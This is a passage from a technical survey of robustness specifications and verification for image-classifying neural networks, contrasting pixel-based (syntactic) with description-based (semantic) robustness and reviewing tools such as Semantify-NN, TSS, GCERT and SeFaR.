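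Building such files by hand is laborious and error-prone. *The CAISAR Platform* describes a tool that automates this. The tool's specification language lets a user apply a network to several inputs, or several networks to one input, in a single formula. CAISAR then edits the networks' computation graphs to produce queries for existing verifiers.

The drawback of merging is that the file no longer records that its two halves are the same network. A verifier that bounds the merged network keeps the link between the inputs, but without that record it would not normally match each neuron with its counterpart. In the two-input example, matching them improves the bound from 0.7 to 0.4 or better. Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB lets the user declare that the two networks are the same, so a verifier could use difference tracking when the declaration is present.

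However, the format doesn't include benchmark problems. Athavale and colleagues note that no standard set exists for global robustness, so they had to collect networks from earlier papers. TwoSafe and SABRE both report results on ACAS Xu, but they use different definitions, different domains and distances of 0.001 and 0.1, so readers can't tell from the published numbers which verifier is better.

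## Syntactic and semantic robustness: similar data or similar meaning

Nearly every specification so far has measured similarity on the numbers that the network receives, which makes it syntactic. In general form, a network f is syntactically robust on a domain D if

for all x and x′ in D, if d(x, x′) ≤ ε, then f(x) ≈ f(x′).

Here d is a distance between raw inputs, such as L∞, and ≈ stands for any of the earlier ways to compare outputs, such as requiring the same label or scores within δ of each other. Fixing x gives the local version.

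Semantic robustness starts from a description of what the input depicts. The semantic feature space S is the set of these descriptions. For the road sign, a description s could list the type of sign, its angle to the camera, its distance and the strength of the light. A renderer R turns the description into an image x = R(s). Seshia and colleagues require that

for all s, s′, x and x′, if s ≈ₛ s′, x = R(s) and x′ = R(s′), then f(x) ≈ f(x′),

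where ≈ₛ means that two descriptions are similar. If R produces exactly one image per description, this says that f(R(s)) ≈ f(R(s′)) whenever s ≈ₛ s′. The renderer and the network together form a single function from descriptions to scores, and semantic robustness of f is just ordinary robustness of that combined function. Most of what the earlier sections established about global robustness therefore carries over, including the problems.

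To get the local version, we fix one description s:

for every s′ in S, if s′ ≈ₛ s, then f(R(s′)) ≈ f(R(s)).

Jain, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing and Improving Neural Networks by Generating Semantic Counterexamples through Differentiable Rendering*, use this version and say that in practice "similar" usually means within a norm ball around s. They doubt that a single distance suits such a space, because its features differ in kind. It's unclear whether turning a sign by five degrees is a larger change than moving it by two metres, and adding 0.1 to a category such as "rain" is meaningless. An engineer can avoid part of the problem by giving each feature its own tolerance, such as ten degrees for angle and 20% for light.

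Seshia and colleagues mention that R may take additional parameters, which the formula omits for simplicity. If one of these is sensor noise, two photographs of the same scene differ, and a specification has to state whether the noise may vary between them.

The vocabulary has also changed. The 2018 paper calls the set of raw inputs the "concrete feature space". The word "syntactic" comes from Seshia's 2021 talk, whose diagram of the renderer still uses the label "Concrete Input Space". Both terms refer to the same set X. The raw inputs of ACAS Xu are already meaningful, so no renderer is needed, and the two kinds of robustness coincide if they use the same measure of similarity.

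### Why neither kind implies the other

Four changes to an image of a handwritten digit, with 28 by 28 pixels, show how far pixel distance and content can diverge.

| Change | L∞ distance | L2 distance | Digit shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brighten every pixel by 0.2 | 0.2 | 5.6 | The same |
| Move a vertical stroke 20 pixels high by one pixel | 1 | 6.3 | The same |
| Redraw 20 pixels of a certain 3 | Up to 1 | Up to 4.5 | A 5 |
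| Edit by hand, changing each pixel by at most 0.4 | Up to 0.4 | Up to 11.2 | Usually a different one |

The brightened image is an L2 distance of 0.2 × √784 = 5.6 from the original, assuming no pixel starts above 0.8. Moving the stroke turns 20 pixels from white to black and another 20 from black to white, which gives a distance of √40 = 6.3. The last two changes come from experiments in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020).

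Under L2, the edit that turns the 3 into a 5 is smaller than either of the harmless changes. An L2 ball around that 3 large enough to contain the brightened copy therefore also contains the 5. Under L∞, the brightening is a small change, but the one-pixel shift has the largest possible distance, greater than that of hand edits that change the digit.

A simple classifier can be syntactically but not semantically robust at a given image. Suppose it answers "stop" if the average brightness is below 0.4 and "yield" otherwise, and the image has an average of 0.25. An L∞ change of 0.1 raises the average to at most 0.35, and an L2 change of 2 raises it by at most 2/28 ≈ 0.07, so the label is the same throughout both norm balls. But brightening the image by 0.2, as a slightly longer exposure might, raises the average to 0.45 and changes the label to "yield".

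A classifier can also be semantically robust without being syntactically robust. Suppose a classifier reads digits perfectly, regardless of lighting or position, and correctly labels the redrawn 3 as a 5. If an image's description is the digit it shows, a 3 and a 5 don't have similar descriptions, so the change of label doesn't violate semantic robustness. But it does violate syntactic robustness in the L2 ball of radius 4.5 around the 3.

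### When the norm ball contains another digit

An ordinary adversarial example changes the network's answer but not the true label. Tramèr and colleagues call this a sensitivity-based example. In an invariance-based example, the true label changes but the network's answer stays the same.

They wrote a program to find such examples without using any particular network. It searches the training images of other digits for the one closest to a test digit, allowing small rotations and shifts, then changes the test digit towards that image as far as the limit permits. One of the researchers also edited 50 test digits by hand under the same kind of limit. Forty people labelled the results, and an attempt succeeded if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label. With an L∞ limit of 0.3, the program succeeded on 21% of its images and the hand edits on 26%. With a limit of 0.4, the figures were 37%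 and 88%.

One of the tested networks was proven to keep the correct label on at least 87% of the MNIST test images under any L∞ change of up to 0.4. On the hand-edited digits at that limit, the network's labels matched the human labels only 12% of the time. The proof was still correct. The network kept its original labels, as the specification requires, but the edits had changed which digits the images showed.

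These images don't violate semantic robustness either, because neither kind of robustness requires two different things to get different answers. They violate the implicit assumption behind syntactic specifications that everything in the norm ball shows the same thing.

Choosing ε more carefully doesn't fully solve the problem. For a given image, let ε* be the size of the smallest change that turns it into an image of something else. A specification with ε above ε* requires a wrong answer, while one with ε below ε* misses harmless changes larger than ε*. The table contains two such changes for L2.

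*Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) describes an extreme case, a classifier that first rounds every pixel to black or white. MNIST pixels are mostly close to one or the other, so the rounding removes even fairly large L∞ changes. It also removes a grey stroke of brightness 0.45, even if that stroke makes the digit a 4 instead of a 1.

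How much this matters for existing proofs depends on the radius. A change of 0.4 is close to half the brightness range. The MNIST proofs in the experiment on training seeds used values of ε between 0.006 and 0.008, about fifty times smaller, and changes of that size are very unlikely to turn one clear digit into another. The problem grows as researchers aim for larger radii. Tramèr and colleagues point to attempts to make classifiers of small colour photographs robust at L∞ = 32/255, about 0.13, although earlier work had shown that changes of this size can blend one class into another. In one of their own examples, from the large photograph collection ImageNet, a change with an L2 distance of 19 replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple, while random noise at the same distance is imperceptible.

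Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing a distance that would remove the conflict is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier. They call such a distance aligned, meaning that every image is closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. The main idea of the proof is that, with an aligned distance, one reference image per digit would be enough to classify any new digit correctly, because the nearest reference image would always have the right label.

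The result rules out a shortcut for syntactic robustness, but it's much less of an obstacle to semantic robustness. A renderer produces an image from a description, such as a stop sign at an angle of ten degrees. Whoever writes the specification therefore already knows what each image shows and doesn't have to work it out from the pixels, which is far harder than drawing the image.

### When syntactic robustness is enough

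There is one case in which a syntactic proof does carry over. Suppose that similar descriptions always render to nearby inputs:

if s ≈ₛ s′, then d(R(s), R(s′)) ≤ ε.

Suppose also that f is globally syntactically robust at this ε on a domain that contains every rendered input. Then f is semantically robust for the same notion of similar outputs.

This holds because, for any two similar descriptions s and s′, the images R(s) and R(s′) both lie in the domain and are at most ε apart. Syntactic robustness then gives f(R(s)) ≈ f(R(s′)), which is what semantic robustness requires. By the same argument, if every description similar to s renders to within ε of R(s), then local syntactic robustness at R(s) implies local semantic robustness at s.

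Whether the condition holds depends on the renderer and the distance, not on the network. In the vertical stroke example, if the brightness of a partly covered pixel is the fraction that the stroke covers, moving the stroke by 0.1 pixels changes no pixel by more than 0.1. A proof of global robustness at ε = 0.1 under L∞ therefore covers all movements of up to 0.1 pixels.

That isn't far. For a movement of a whole pixel, the condition needs ε = 1, and any two images are within that distance of each other. Splitting the movement into ten smaller ones gives a slightly better guarantee. If each changes the scores by less than δ, the whole movement changes them by less than 10δ. If the scores are probabilities and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.5, which is too weak to protect most labels from changing.

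The problem is worse if the renderer makes each pixel white when the stroke covers its centre and black otherwise. An arbitrarily small movement can then flip 40 pixels between black and white, so the condition fails for every ε below 1. Uniform brightening is the most favourable case, because a change of 0.2 in the description changes the image by 0.2 under L∞.

Conversely, semantic robustness implies syntactic robustness if every input in D is a rendering of some description and inputs within ε of each other always come from similar descriptions. Real renderers don't meet these conditions. No renderer of street scenes produces television static, for example, so a proof of semantic robustness doesn't cover the network's behaviour on static. It also doesn't cover photographs to which an attacker has added a faint pattern. In *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning*, Seshia, Jha and Dreossi (2020)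 argue for giving priority to changes that arise naturally in the application, but add that arbitrary pixel changes are still worth considering for security.

### Rotated photographs and latent spaces

Rotation is hard to classify as syntactic or semantic because a short program can rotate a photograph without any information about its content. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2024) reports that a German specification, DIN SPEC 92001-2, classifies robustness by cause instead. It separates robustness to deliberate attacks from robustness to unintended changes in the data, and puts rotation and translation in the second group under the name "spatial robustness".

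Whether a specification is syntactic or semantic depends on the quantity it limits. "At most ten degrees" limits an angle, which is part of a description, so the specification is semantic. Its feature space contains only angles, and its renderer rotates one given photograph. This doesn't guarantee that the meaning is preserved, since a 6 rotated by 180 degrees becomes a 9, so someone still has to choose a range of angles that preserves it. Rotating the photograph also isn't the same as turning the sign itself, because turning the sign makes it look narrower.

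We can state every semantic specification using a distance between raw inputs. For rotation, the distance is the smallest angle that turns one image into the other. More generally, we can call two images close if they are renderings of similar descriptions. We therefore can't distinguish syntactic from semantic specifications by their logical form, only by whether the definition of "similar" draws on what the input depicts.

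A norm ball in the latent space of a generative model is a doubtful case by this criterion. Many such models contain a decoder that turns a short list of random numbers z into a realistic image. The 2018 formula applies unchanged if z replaces s and the decoder replaces R. But the numbers in z need not represent anything a person could name. Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues (2026), in *SeFaR*, object that variations chosen to exercise regions of a latent space may not correspond to meaningful changes. For example, a small ball could contain one value of z that decodes to a 4 and another that decodes to a 9. Such a specification should be called "semantic" only if someone has checked that nearby values of z produce images with the same content.

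### An object that leaves the frame

Suppose that a network detects whether an image contains a car, and that two scenes are similar if the car's position differs by at most ten centimetres. If the car moves out of the picture in steps of ten centimetres or less, each scene is similar to the next. So if "similar outputs" means the same label, the network must give the same answer when the car is fully visible as when the road is empty. The same chain argument showed that the obvious definition of global robustness fails, and here it applies to the combined function of renderer and network.

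Categories in the description don't always break the chain. The type of a road sign is a category, so a scene with a stop sign never counts as similar to one with a yield sign, even if everything else matches. But if the light can fade to nothing, both scenes end in the same black image. The network gives that image one label, and robustness requires the label to stay the same as each scene brightens back to daylight. The classifier therefore can't distinguish the signs at any light level. A gap between two classes in raw input space breaks every chain between them, but in semantic space the renderer can close the gap by mapping two different descriptions to the same image.

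The repairs for global robustness work here too. For instance, the specification can let the network abstain when half the car is out of the picture. Semantic space also makes it practical to restrict the domain. Nobody can write "a recognisable car" as a condition on pixels, but "the light is at least 20% of daylight, and the car is either at least half visible or completely out of the frame" is a short condition on a description. If the excluded stretch is longer than one step, no chain of ten-centimetre steps within the restricted domain leads from "car" to "no car".

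Written requirements can unintentionally contain the same conflict. *SeFaR* tests a driving network against requirements derived from Virginia's traffic law. The car must not accelerate if another vehicle is in front of it, in the same lane and within 10 metres. At a green light with no such vehicle, it must accelerate. At a green light, the car must therefore not accelerate if a vehicle is 9.9 metres ahead in its lane, but must accelerate if that vehicle is 10.1 metres ahead. A network that meets both requirements cannot also keep the same yes-or-no decision under every 20-centimetre change in distance. It can still satisfy a limit on how much its output changes, because the acceleration can pass smoothly through zero at 10 metres.

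### Semantic invariance and semantic specifications

Semantic invariance, from the 2018 survey, is one of two other properties with similar names. It divides the inputs into classes X₁, X₂, X₃, … and requires exactly the same output for any two inputs in the same class. It uses no distance or ε. A chain of equivalent inputs stays within one class, so different classes may still get different outputs.

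If a car fits in a box of 20 by 20 pixels and the image is 28 by 28, the class of its shifted copies has 9 × 9 = 81 members, one for each whole-pixel position. Running the network on all 81 shows whether it classifies that car consistently. "Shifted by at most one pixel" would not define such classes, since two small shifts can add up to a larger one. The classes also have to be disjoint, so the black image that could show either a stop sign or a yield sign can't belong to the classes of both.

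*SeFaR* uses the term "semantic-feature robustness" for something closer to invariance. In the basic definition, which it takes from earlier work, the network's output must stay exactly the same after an edit of any size to a chosen feature, such as the colour of the vehicle ahead. *SeFaR* then relaxes this to allow the outputs to differ, as long as a network that meets a requirement on the original image also meets it on the edited one. A network that brakes harder behind a truck than behind a small car would fail the basic definition but could pass the relaxed one.

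The edited feature must be irrelevant to whether the requirement applies. Suppose a requirement forbids passing a stopped school bus, and an edit turns the bus into an ordinary car. The requirement no longer applies, so the network's new answer is not evidence about its robustness. *SeFaR* leaves it to experts in the application to decide which features are irrelevant.

Qin, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019), in *Verification of Non-linear Specifications for Neural Networks*, use "semantic specification" in another sense. The allowed changes to the input still form an ordinary norm ball, but mistakes count more when the labels differ more in meaning. For example, confusing a hamster with a mouse is less serious than confusing it with a truck. The specification assigns a distance to each pair of labels and limits the average distance from the true label, weighted by the network's probabilities.

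Suppose "mouse" is at distance 0.1 from "hamster" and "truck" is at distance 1. For a picture of a hamster, probabilities of 0.55 for "hamster", 0.40 for "mouse" and 0.05 for "truck" give an average distance from "hamster" of 0.04 + 0.05 = 0.09. If "mouse" and "truck" swap probabilities, the average is 0.405. A robustness specification based only on the predicted label and its confidence would treat these two cases the same, because neither changes. In the terms of the 2018 formula, Qin and colleagues compare outputs by meaning and inputs syntactically, but a specification could compare both by meaning.

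### Who can write down the semantic space?

The most serious objection to semantic robustness is that its definition requires a complete list of what a photograph can show and a function that turns each entry into pixels, and nobody has either for ordinary photographs. Seshia and colleagues concede that much work remains on characterising semantic feature spaces and the rendering process.

Working in pixels does not avoid the problem. In *RBT4DNN*, Mozumder, Toledo and colleagues (2025) describe how hard it would be to express "a vehicle is in the same lane" as a condition on images of 900 by 256 pixels. The condition would have to cover every type and colour of vehicle, every position within the lane, every curve of the road, and lane markings that are solid, dashed or worn. Global syntactic robustness has the same problem with its domain D, but the problem is more visible in semantic robustness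 because its formula includes S and R explicitly.

One reply is to describe only a few features and leave everything else as it is. The smallest example is rotating a single photograph. Jain and colleagues also use a tool that estimates a partial description from an image, such as the positions and colours of the cars, and then renders the image again with those features changed. Even a small space can reveal problems. An image classifier they tested classified 98.6% of rendered objects correctly, but random rotations of up to 43 degrees in either direction reduced this to 58.2%, and it misclassified every bus. A proof over a partial space covers only the features in it, so a proof over angles alone does not cover rain.

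Another reply is to use a simulator, in which the semantic space is the list of parameters and R is the program. This gives an exact specification, but only for simulated images. *SeFaR* notes that simulators have limited realism and can vary only what their parameters cover. A network could be robust in every simulated scene and still fail on a real wet road because the program doesn't reproduce the road's reflections.

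The newest approach is to learn the renderer from data. *RBT4DNN* labels training images with terms such as "within 10 meters" and "in the same lane", adapts a text-to-image model to them, and then generates test images from the wording of the requirement. Without this adaptation, the images looked plausible but included cars driving in the wrong direction and shifts in camera height. *SeFaR* instead edits existing images, following a written instruction to change one feature and preserve the rest. Its lists of features can include a placeholder for features not yet named. In one test, the system identified the colour teal as a cause of failures, although it was not on the original list.

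With a learned renderer, each image is no longer guaranteed to match its description. In *SeFaR*'s experiments, automatic checks found that an average of 93.4% of the edited images still satisfied the requirement's condition. Only 71.4% did so when the edits changed the density of trees in scenes with a green light, although manual inspection suggested that the checkers were wrong about many of the apparent failures. The checkers for the driving images were right only 94.5% of the time. The same instruction can also produce a different image on each run, so R is no longer a fixed function.

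These uncertainties are tolerable when searching for failures, because a person can look at each counterexample and discard any image that doesn't show what it should. A proof covers whatever R produces, without a person checking each image, so an error in the renderer becomes an error in the specification that no verifier will detect.

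## Checking semantic robustness in images

Semantic robustness of a network f is ordinary robustness of the combined function f(R(s)), where the renderer R turns a description s into an image. The description is often just an angle or a change in brightness. An engineer can write R as extra layers in front of f and check the combined network with verifiers made for norm balls, which then take s as input instead of the pixels.

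### One number in place of 784

Suppose a classifier labels 784-pixel images "stop" or "yield", and its lead for "stop" over "yield" is the sum of 392 pixels minus the sum of the other 392. For one image, the lead is 10 and every pixel lies between 0.2 and 0.8. If each pixel can change independently by up to 0.2, the lead can fall by 784 × 0.2 = 156.8, so the classifier isn't robust in the L∞ ball of radius 0.2 around the image. Brightening the whole image by b adds the same amount to both sums, so the lead stays at 10 for every b from 0 to 0.2.

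A verifier can prove this only if it keeps b as one unknown shared by all pixels. If it first converts the brightness change into a separate range for each pixel, from x to x + 0.2, the bound must allow for the subtracted pixels rising while the others stay the same. The lower bound on the lead then drops to 10 − 78.4 = −68.4, and the proof fails.

The renderer also adds a nonlinearity, because no pixel can become brighter than white. A pixel that starts at x ends at x + b − ReLU(x + b − 1), which adds one ReLU neuron per pixel. For example, a paler image might again have a lead of 10, with 250 pixels of each sum starting at 0.9. These pixels all reach white at b = 0.1, so they still cancel and the true lead is still 10. But the verifier encloses each of the 500 bent curves in its own strip, 0.05 high, and treats the errors as independent. The errors can add up to 250 × 0.05 = 12.5, so the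 lower bound falls to −2.5.

Splitting the range at b = 0.1 removes the error, since all of these neurons are off below that point and on above it. Splitting the range of this one parameter leaves two subproblems to solve, whereas halving the range of each of 784 free pixels would leave 2⁷⁸⁴ subproblems.

### Extra layers for hue and rotation

*Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations* (Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues, 2019) builds such layers for hue, saturation, lightness, brightness with contrast, and rotation. The paper's tool, Semantify-NN, takes a trained classifier and one image, and searches for the largest change under which an existing verifier can prove that the label stays the same.

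Colour suits this method because its formulas consist of straight pieces. On a colour wheel numbered from 0 to 6, the amount of red at hue h is

1 + ReLU(h − 2) + ReLU(h − 4) − ReLU(h − 1) − ReLU(h − 5),

which is 1 at pure red (h = 0) and 0 at cyan (h = 3). A single layer therefore reproduces the change of hue exactly.

Rotation is much harder. A pixel of the rotated image usually comes from a point between the original pixels, so the renderer has to interpolate by taking a weighted average of the pixels around that point. In Semantify-NN, each pixel's weight is proportional to 1 minus its distance from the point, and zero beyond one pixel. As the angle grows, the weight of a given original pixel in a given output pixel is zero for most of the range, except for a brief, large spike that straight lines enclose very loosely.

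For example, if a black image with one white pixel, ten pixels from the centre, is rotated by between 0 and 60 degrees, the white dot travels along an arc about 10.5 pixels long. Every pixel on the arc is bright at some angles and black at others. If the verifier keeps only a range of brightness values for each pixel, those ranges also allow an image in which the whole arc is white, and one with no dot at all.

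Tighter bounds solve only part of this problem. Mohapatra and colleagues prove that when a verifier covers a range of images with one set of linear bounds, its proof also covers every blend of those images, as in a double exposure. Blending brightened images gives another brightened image, as long as no pixel reaches white, but blending an upright 1 with a 1 turned by 90 degrees gives a cross. If the network gives some blend a different label, no proof of this kind can succeed for the whole range, even if the network classifies every rotated image correctly.

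The range therefore has to be cut into slices. Proving each slice separately would have taken about 40,000 slices for rotation on handwritten digits and small photographs. Semantify-NN mostly uses implicit splitting, which needs less computation. It computes every neuron's range for each slice, merges these ranges, and builds one set of linear bounds from the result. Since one set of bounds still covers all blends, the tool also divides the rotation into intervals of half a degree, each with 100 implicit slices.

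| Change | Network's task | Proved with the added layers alone | Proved with splitting | Smallest change found that flips the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hue | CIFAR-10 photographs | 24° | 108° | 118° |
| Hue | German road signs | 46° | 139° | 143° |
| Rotation | MNIST digits | 0.17° | 43.3° | 48.0° |
| Rotation | CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.008° | 10.7° | 30.8° |
| Rotation | German road signs | 0.04° | 31.5° | 33.4° |

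(These are averages over 200 test images. Hue is converted to degrees on the colour wheel.)

For hue changes on road signs, the added layers gave a proof for 46°, while converting the change into a separate range for each pixel gave one for only about 5.5°. In most rows, splitting leaves only a small undecided gap between the proof and the attack, but for rotated photographs the gap runs from 10.7° to 30.8° on average. The experiments used one randomly chosen wrong label per image, so a proof against all wrong labels could cover a smaller range.

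The road-sign result shows that people still have to judge which range to use. A hue shift of 139° turns a red border green, and a driver might not read the altered sign as the same one.

Checking translation doesn't require such methods, because an image can be shifted to only finitely many whole-pixel positions. Mohapatra and colleagues ran the networks on all of them, which took less than 1.5 seconds per image.

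### Random transformations and a probabilistic certificate

Bounding every neuron gets harder as networks grow. *TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) avoids this by treating the classifier as a black box. It replaces a classifier h with a smoothed classifier g, which applies many random transformations to the input, runs h on each result and returns the most likely label.

Suppose g brightens a photograph by random amounts drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2, and h labels 90% of the results "stop". If someone has already brightened the photograph by δ, the curve is centred on δ instead of zero. In the worst case, the 10% of amounts that lead to a wrong label are all those above 0.256, or 1.28 standard deviations. As δ grows, more draws exceed 0.256, but they remain a minority until δ itself reaches 0.256. So g still returns "stop" for every smaller δ, whatever h computes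 internally.

The argument assumes that brightening by δ and then by b is the same as brightening once by δ + b. Li and colleagues call a transformation resolvable if applying it twice is always equivalent to applying it once with another parameter. Their examples include brightness, contrast, translation and Gaussian blur. Brightness is resolvable only if pixel values are not clipped. With clipping at 1, a pixel at 0.9 that is raised by 0.2 and then lowered by 0.2 ends at 0.8 instead of returning to 0.9.

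Rotation isn't resolvable because each turn interpolates the image again, so two turns of ten degrees blur it more than one turn of twenty. Li and colleagues class rotation and scaling as "differentially resolvable". For these transformations, they choose a set of angles or scales and compute an upper limit on how far the image at any other setting can be from the image at the nearest chosen one. If g is robust to pixel changes of that size at every chosen setting, it is robust over the whole range. This applies the earlier rule, that syntactic robustness is enough when similar descriptions render to nearby images, to steps small enough for it to hold.

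The method worked on much larger problems than other verifiers of its time could handle. On ImageNet, a large photograph collection, Li and colleagues certified the correct label for 30.4% of images under every rotation of up to 30 degrees in either direction. For comparison, random brightness changes of up to 40% cut the accuracy of an ordinary ImageNet classifier from 74.4% to 21.8%.

Yuan, Wang and Su (2023), in *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks*, object that a certificate which holds only with some probability is less suitable for uses such as driving. The uncertainty, however, is in the estimate of how often h answers "stop", since g can try only a finite number of random changes. If the estimate is right, the guarantee covers every angle or brightness in the range. The chance of error can also be small. A face-recognition study described below used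 10,000 samples per certificate and allowed a 0.1% chance of error, so the expected number of wrong certificates among 500 is at most 0.5. It may matter more to users that the certificate applies to g, not h, and that each certified answer takes thousands of runs.

*Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) studies networks that label every pixel of a street scene or a medical scan. The allowed changes are weighted sums of fixed noise images. The method uses no renderer, but if one of the noise images were plain white, its weight would be a change in brightness. The method draws weights at random and computes a set that contains the outputs for, say, 99.9% of future draws, with a chosen level of confidence. An image's labels could still change at a few particular weights, which a TSS certificate would rule out. Hashemi and colleagues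 accept this weaker guarantee because deterministic verifiers can't handle segmentation networks of this size.

### Fog, closed eyes and other changes without a formula

All the renderers so far rely on a formula, but nobody has a formula for fog or for closing a person's eyes. Yuan and colleagues instead use a generative model, whose decoder G turns a list of numbers z into an image. Their tool, GCERT, works in five steps.

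1. Retrain the generative model a little, so that the content of its images changes gradually as z moves.
2. Find a z for which G(z) reproduces the given image.
3. Calculate how each pixel responds to a small change in each number in z, and from this derive perpendicular directions that each alter one property, such as the hair or the eyes.
4. Choose a direction and a maximum distance, which gives a straight line segment from z to some z′.
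5. Verify the combined network f(G(z)) for every point on the segment.

Restricting the check to a line greatly reduces the computation needed. A ReLU network maps a straight line of inputs to a chain of straight segments, with a corner wherever a neuron switches on or off. (In the brightness example, the only corner was at b = 0.1.) A verifier can compute the whole chain exactly. For a fixed number of layers, the time this takes grows polynomially with the number of neurons per layer, whereas exact methods for a whole region can take exponential time.

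On MNIST, this exact check took between one and four seconds per image. A network with three fully connected layers gave the same label for rotations of up to 41.1° on average, and a six-layer convolutional network did so for rotations of up to 72.3°. After training on rotated, shifted and rescaled digits, the six-layer network's average rose to 90°.

GCERT can also bound the share of the segment on which the answer stays the same. For a network that decides whether two photographs show the same person, that share was between 95.0% and 98.1% for changes of hair colour, but only between 60.3% and 69.7% for changes that closed or opened the eyes or added glasses. For a network that steers a car, Yuan and colleagues used a faster, incomplete verifier, which proved the steering decision stable for 96.2% of images in light fog and 61.7% in heavy fog. For the remaining images, the decision may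 be unstable, or the verifier may have failed to prove it stable.

Yuan and colleagues argue that the segment contains all images with the chosen change and no others. Their argument requires the distance between two points in the latent space to match the difference in content between their images, up to a constant factor. But nobody can compute the difference in content, which they call an "implicit metric". The retraining encourages this match but doesn't guarantee it.

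GCERT also defines an altered image as one that G produces along the chosen direction. A real photograph of the same person with closed eyes may not be on the segment, in which case the proof doesn't apply to it. GCERT also doesn't cover changes missing from the generator's training data, although Yuan and colleagues found that a few dozen extra images were enough to add a new change.

### When the renderer is wrong

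A proof about f(R(s)) applies to a real image only if R can produce that image from one of the allowed descriptions. Two formulas for the same rotation can give different pixel values. Suppose a rotated pixel comes from a point 0.3 pixels to the right of a white pixel and 0.3 above it, and all the other pixels are black. Bilinear interpolation, which TSS uses, makes the new pixel 0.49, while Semantify-NN's formula makes it 0.54. The difference of 0.05 is more than six times the radius of the MNIST proofs in the training-seed experiment. A certificate for one formula therefore may not cover an image rotated with a different one.

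This also complicates comparisons between tools. For rotations of up to 30 degrees either way, DeepG, an earlier tool, computes a range for each pixel that is 0.120 wide on average, compared with 0.075 for GCERT. But DeepG's ranges enclose the images that a rotation formula produces, while GCERT's enclose the images that its generator produces. GCERT's ranges could be narrower partly because its generator doesn't reproduce some rotated images.

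Yuan and colleagues tested the generator by producing pairs of images that differed by a known amount of rotation, translation, scaling or shearing, and sampling images from the segment between them. In all 10,000 checks, the amount of change in the sampled image fell between the amounts at the two ends. They measured the change on a rectangle drawn around the digit and didn't compare pixels with a true rotation, since different interpolation formulas give different pixels. The result supports the claim of gradual change, but doesn't show how far the generated images are from real ones.

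*SeFaR* measures a learned renderer's errors more directly, by automatically checking edited driving scenes. At the average error rate it reports, about one in fifteen images covered by a proof might not show what the specification assumes.

One way to allow for such errors is to add a norm ball to the renderer's output and prove robustness for R(s) + n, where n is any pixel change of size at most ρ. The proof then covers every real image within ρ of a rendered one. Someone has to measure ρ on real images, and it can be large. In the earlier example of a vertical stroke moved by half a pixel, a renderer with soft edges gives the edge pixels a value of 0.5, while one with hard edges makes them black or white. This difference alone requires ρ = 0.5 under L∞, which is far too large for most proofs.

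A larger ρ doesn't help with large changes that the renderer leaves out, such as a sticker on the sign.

### Attacks through a renderer

Falsification searches for counterexamples without trying to prove that none exist, so it requires much less of a renderer than verification does. The attack has to run the renderer, and usually compute its gradients, but it doesn't have to compute any bounds.

Jain and colleagues, who tested classifiers on rotated objects, also used a differentiable renderer to attack SqueezeDet, a network that detects objects such as cars in street scenes. They took the scenes from Virtual KITTI, a collection of computer-generated driving videos. A renderer is differentiable if one can calculate how each pixel changes when a number in the scene's description changes. The attack combines these rates with the rates at which the detector's error changes with each pixel, to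 find how to move a car or alter its colour so that the error grows. It then makes that change, renders the scene again and repeats. The gradient attack on pixels uses the same principle, but this attack changes the scene itself, for example by moving a car, so a person can look at the image and judge whether the mistake matters.

The attack only has to render the scenes it tests, but a proof for the same detector would have to enclose every image the renderer can produce as a car moves, including changes in every pixel the car covers or uncovers.

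But a failed attack doesn't prove that a network is robust, and a weak attack can be very misleading. In *Towards Assessing and Characterizing the Semantic Robustness of Face Recognition*, Pérez, Alfarra and colleagues (2022) attacked three face-recognition networks through StyleGAN, a generator of realistic faces. They varied pose, age, gender, smile and eyeglasses within limits that, in their judgement, kept each face recognisable as the same person. Under a gradient attack on 5,000 faces, the most robust network, ArcFace, was still correct on 84.9% of them, and the least robust on 71.0%. Another attack, which looks for the smallest successful change, fooled ArcFace on all 5,000 faces, but only three of its changes were within the limits. Judged by that attack alone, ArcFace would have seemed almost perfectly robust to changes within the limits, although the gradient attack fooled it on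 about 15% of the faces.

Pérez and colleagues also used smoothing to certify the networks, randomly changing the same five attributes. They obtained certificates covering the chosen limits for very few faces, and concluded from this that stronger attacks could fool the networks. That doesn't follow, because a missing certificate isn't a counterexample, and the certificates apply to smoothed versions of the networks, while the attacks targeted the originals. For most of the faces on which the attacks failed, we still don't know whether a harmful change exists.

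They note that StyleGAN sometimes produces visible defects, that its training data are probably biased, and that changing one attribute also changes others to some extent. To be certified, the network has to classify the defective images correctly too, and they may be the reason it fails.

### From one photograph to every scene

Most of these proofs are local in s because the photograph is a fixed part of the renderer. Semantify-NN's rotation layer contains the pixels of one image and takes only an angle as input. GCERT's segment begins at the z of one image. A proof covering all photographs would have to let the pixels vary too, which brings back the 784 free numbers and the question of which images are meaningful.

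Adding parameters also greatly increases the computation required. Half-degree intervals divide a rotation of 46 degrees into 92 parts. Three parameters, each divided into 92 parts, give 92³ = 778,688 combinations, and five give about 6.6 billion. GCERT's exact method has a similar limitation, because it needs little computation only when the input is a line.

A simulator offers a way around the fixed photograph, since it draws every image from a description. Girard-Satabin, Charpiat and colleagues, in *CAMUS*, a framework from 2020, propose to verify properties of the form

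for every s in S, Φ(s, f(R(s))),

where Φ is a condition on the scene and the network's output together. Because s states where the pedestrians are, Φ can require the network to find them, and not just to give similar answers for similar scenes. A single scene is enough to show a violation, so this is a trace property and needs no second copy of the network.

Girard-Satabin and colleagues suggest splitting a driving system into a perception network p, which recovers the description s from the image R(s), and a reasoning part, which decides what to do. For every s, p(R(s)) must lie within ε of s. This has to be proved only once for a given simulator, even if the traffic rules for the reasoning part change.

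This requirement also yields global semantic robustness without a separate proof. If two scenes are δ apart and p recovers each to within ε, its outputs differ by at most δ + 2ε. But p cannot meet the requirement if very different scenes produce the same image, such as a stop sign and a yield sign in complete darkness. The specification has to exclude such scenes or require p to recover only the features visible in the image.

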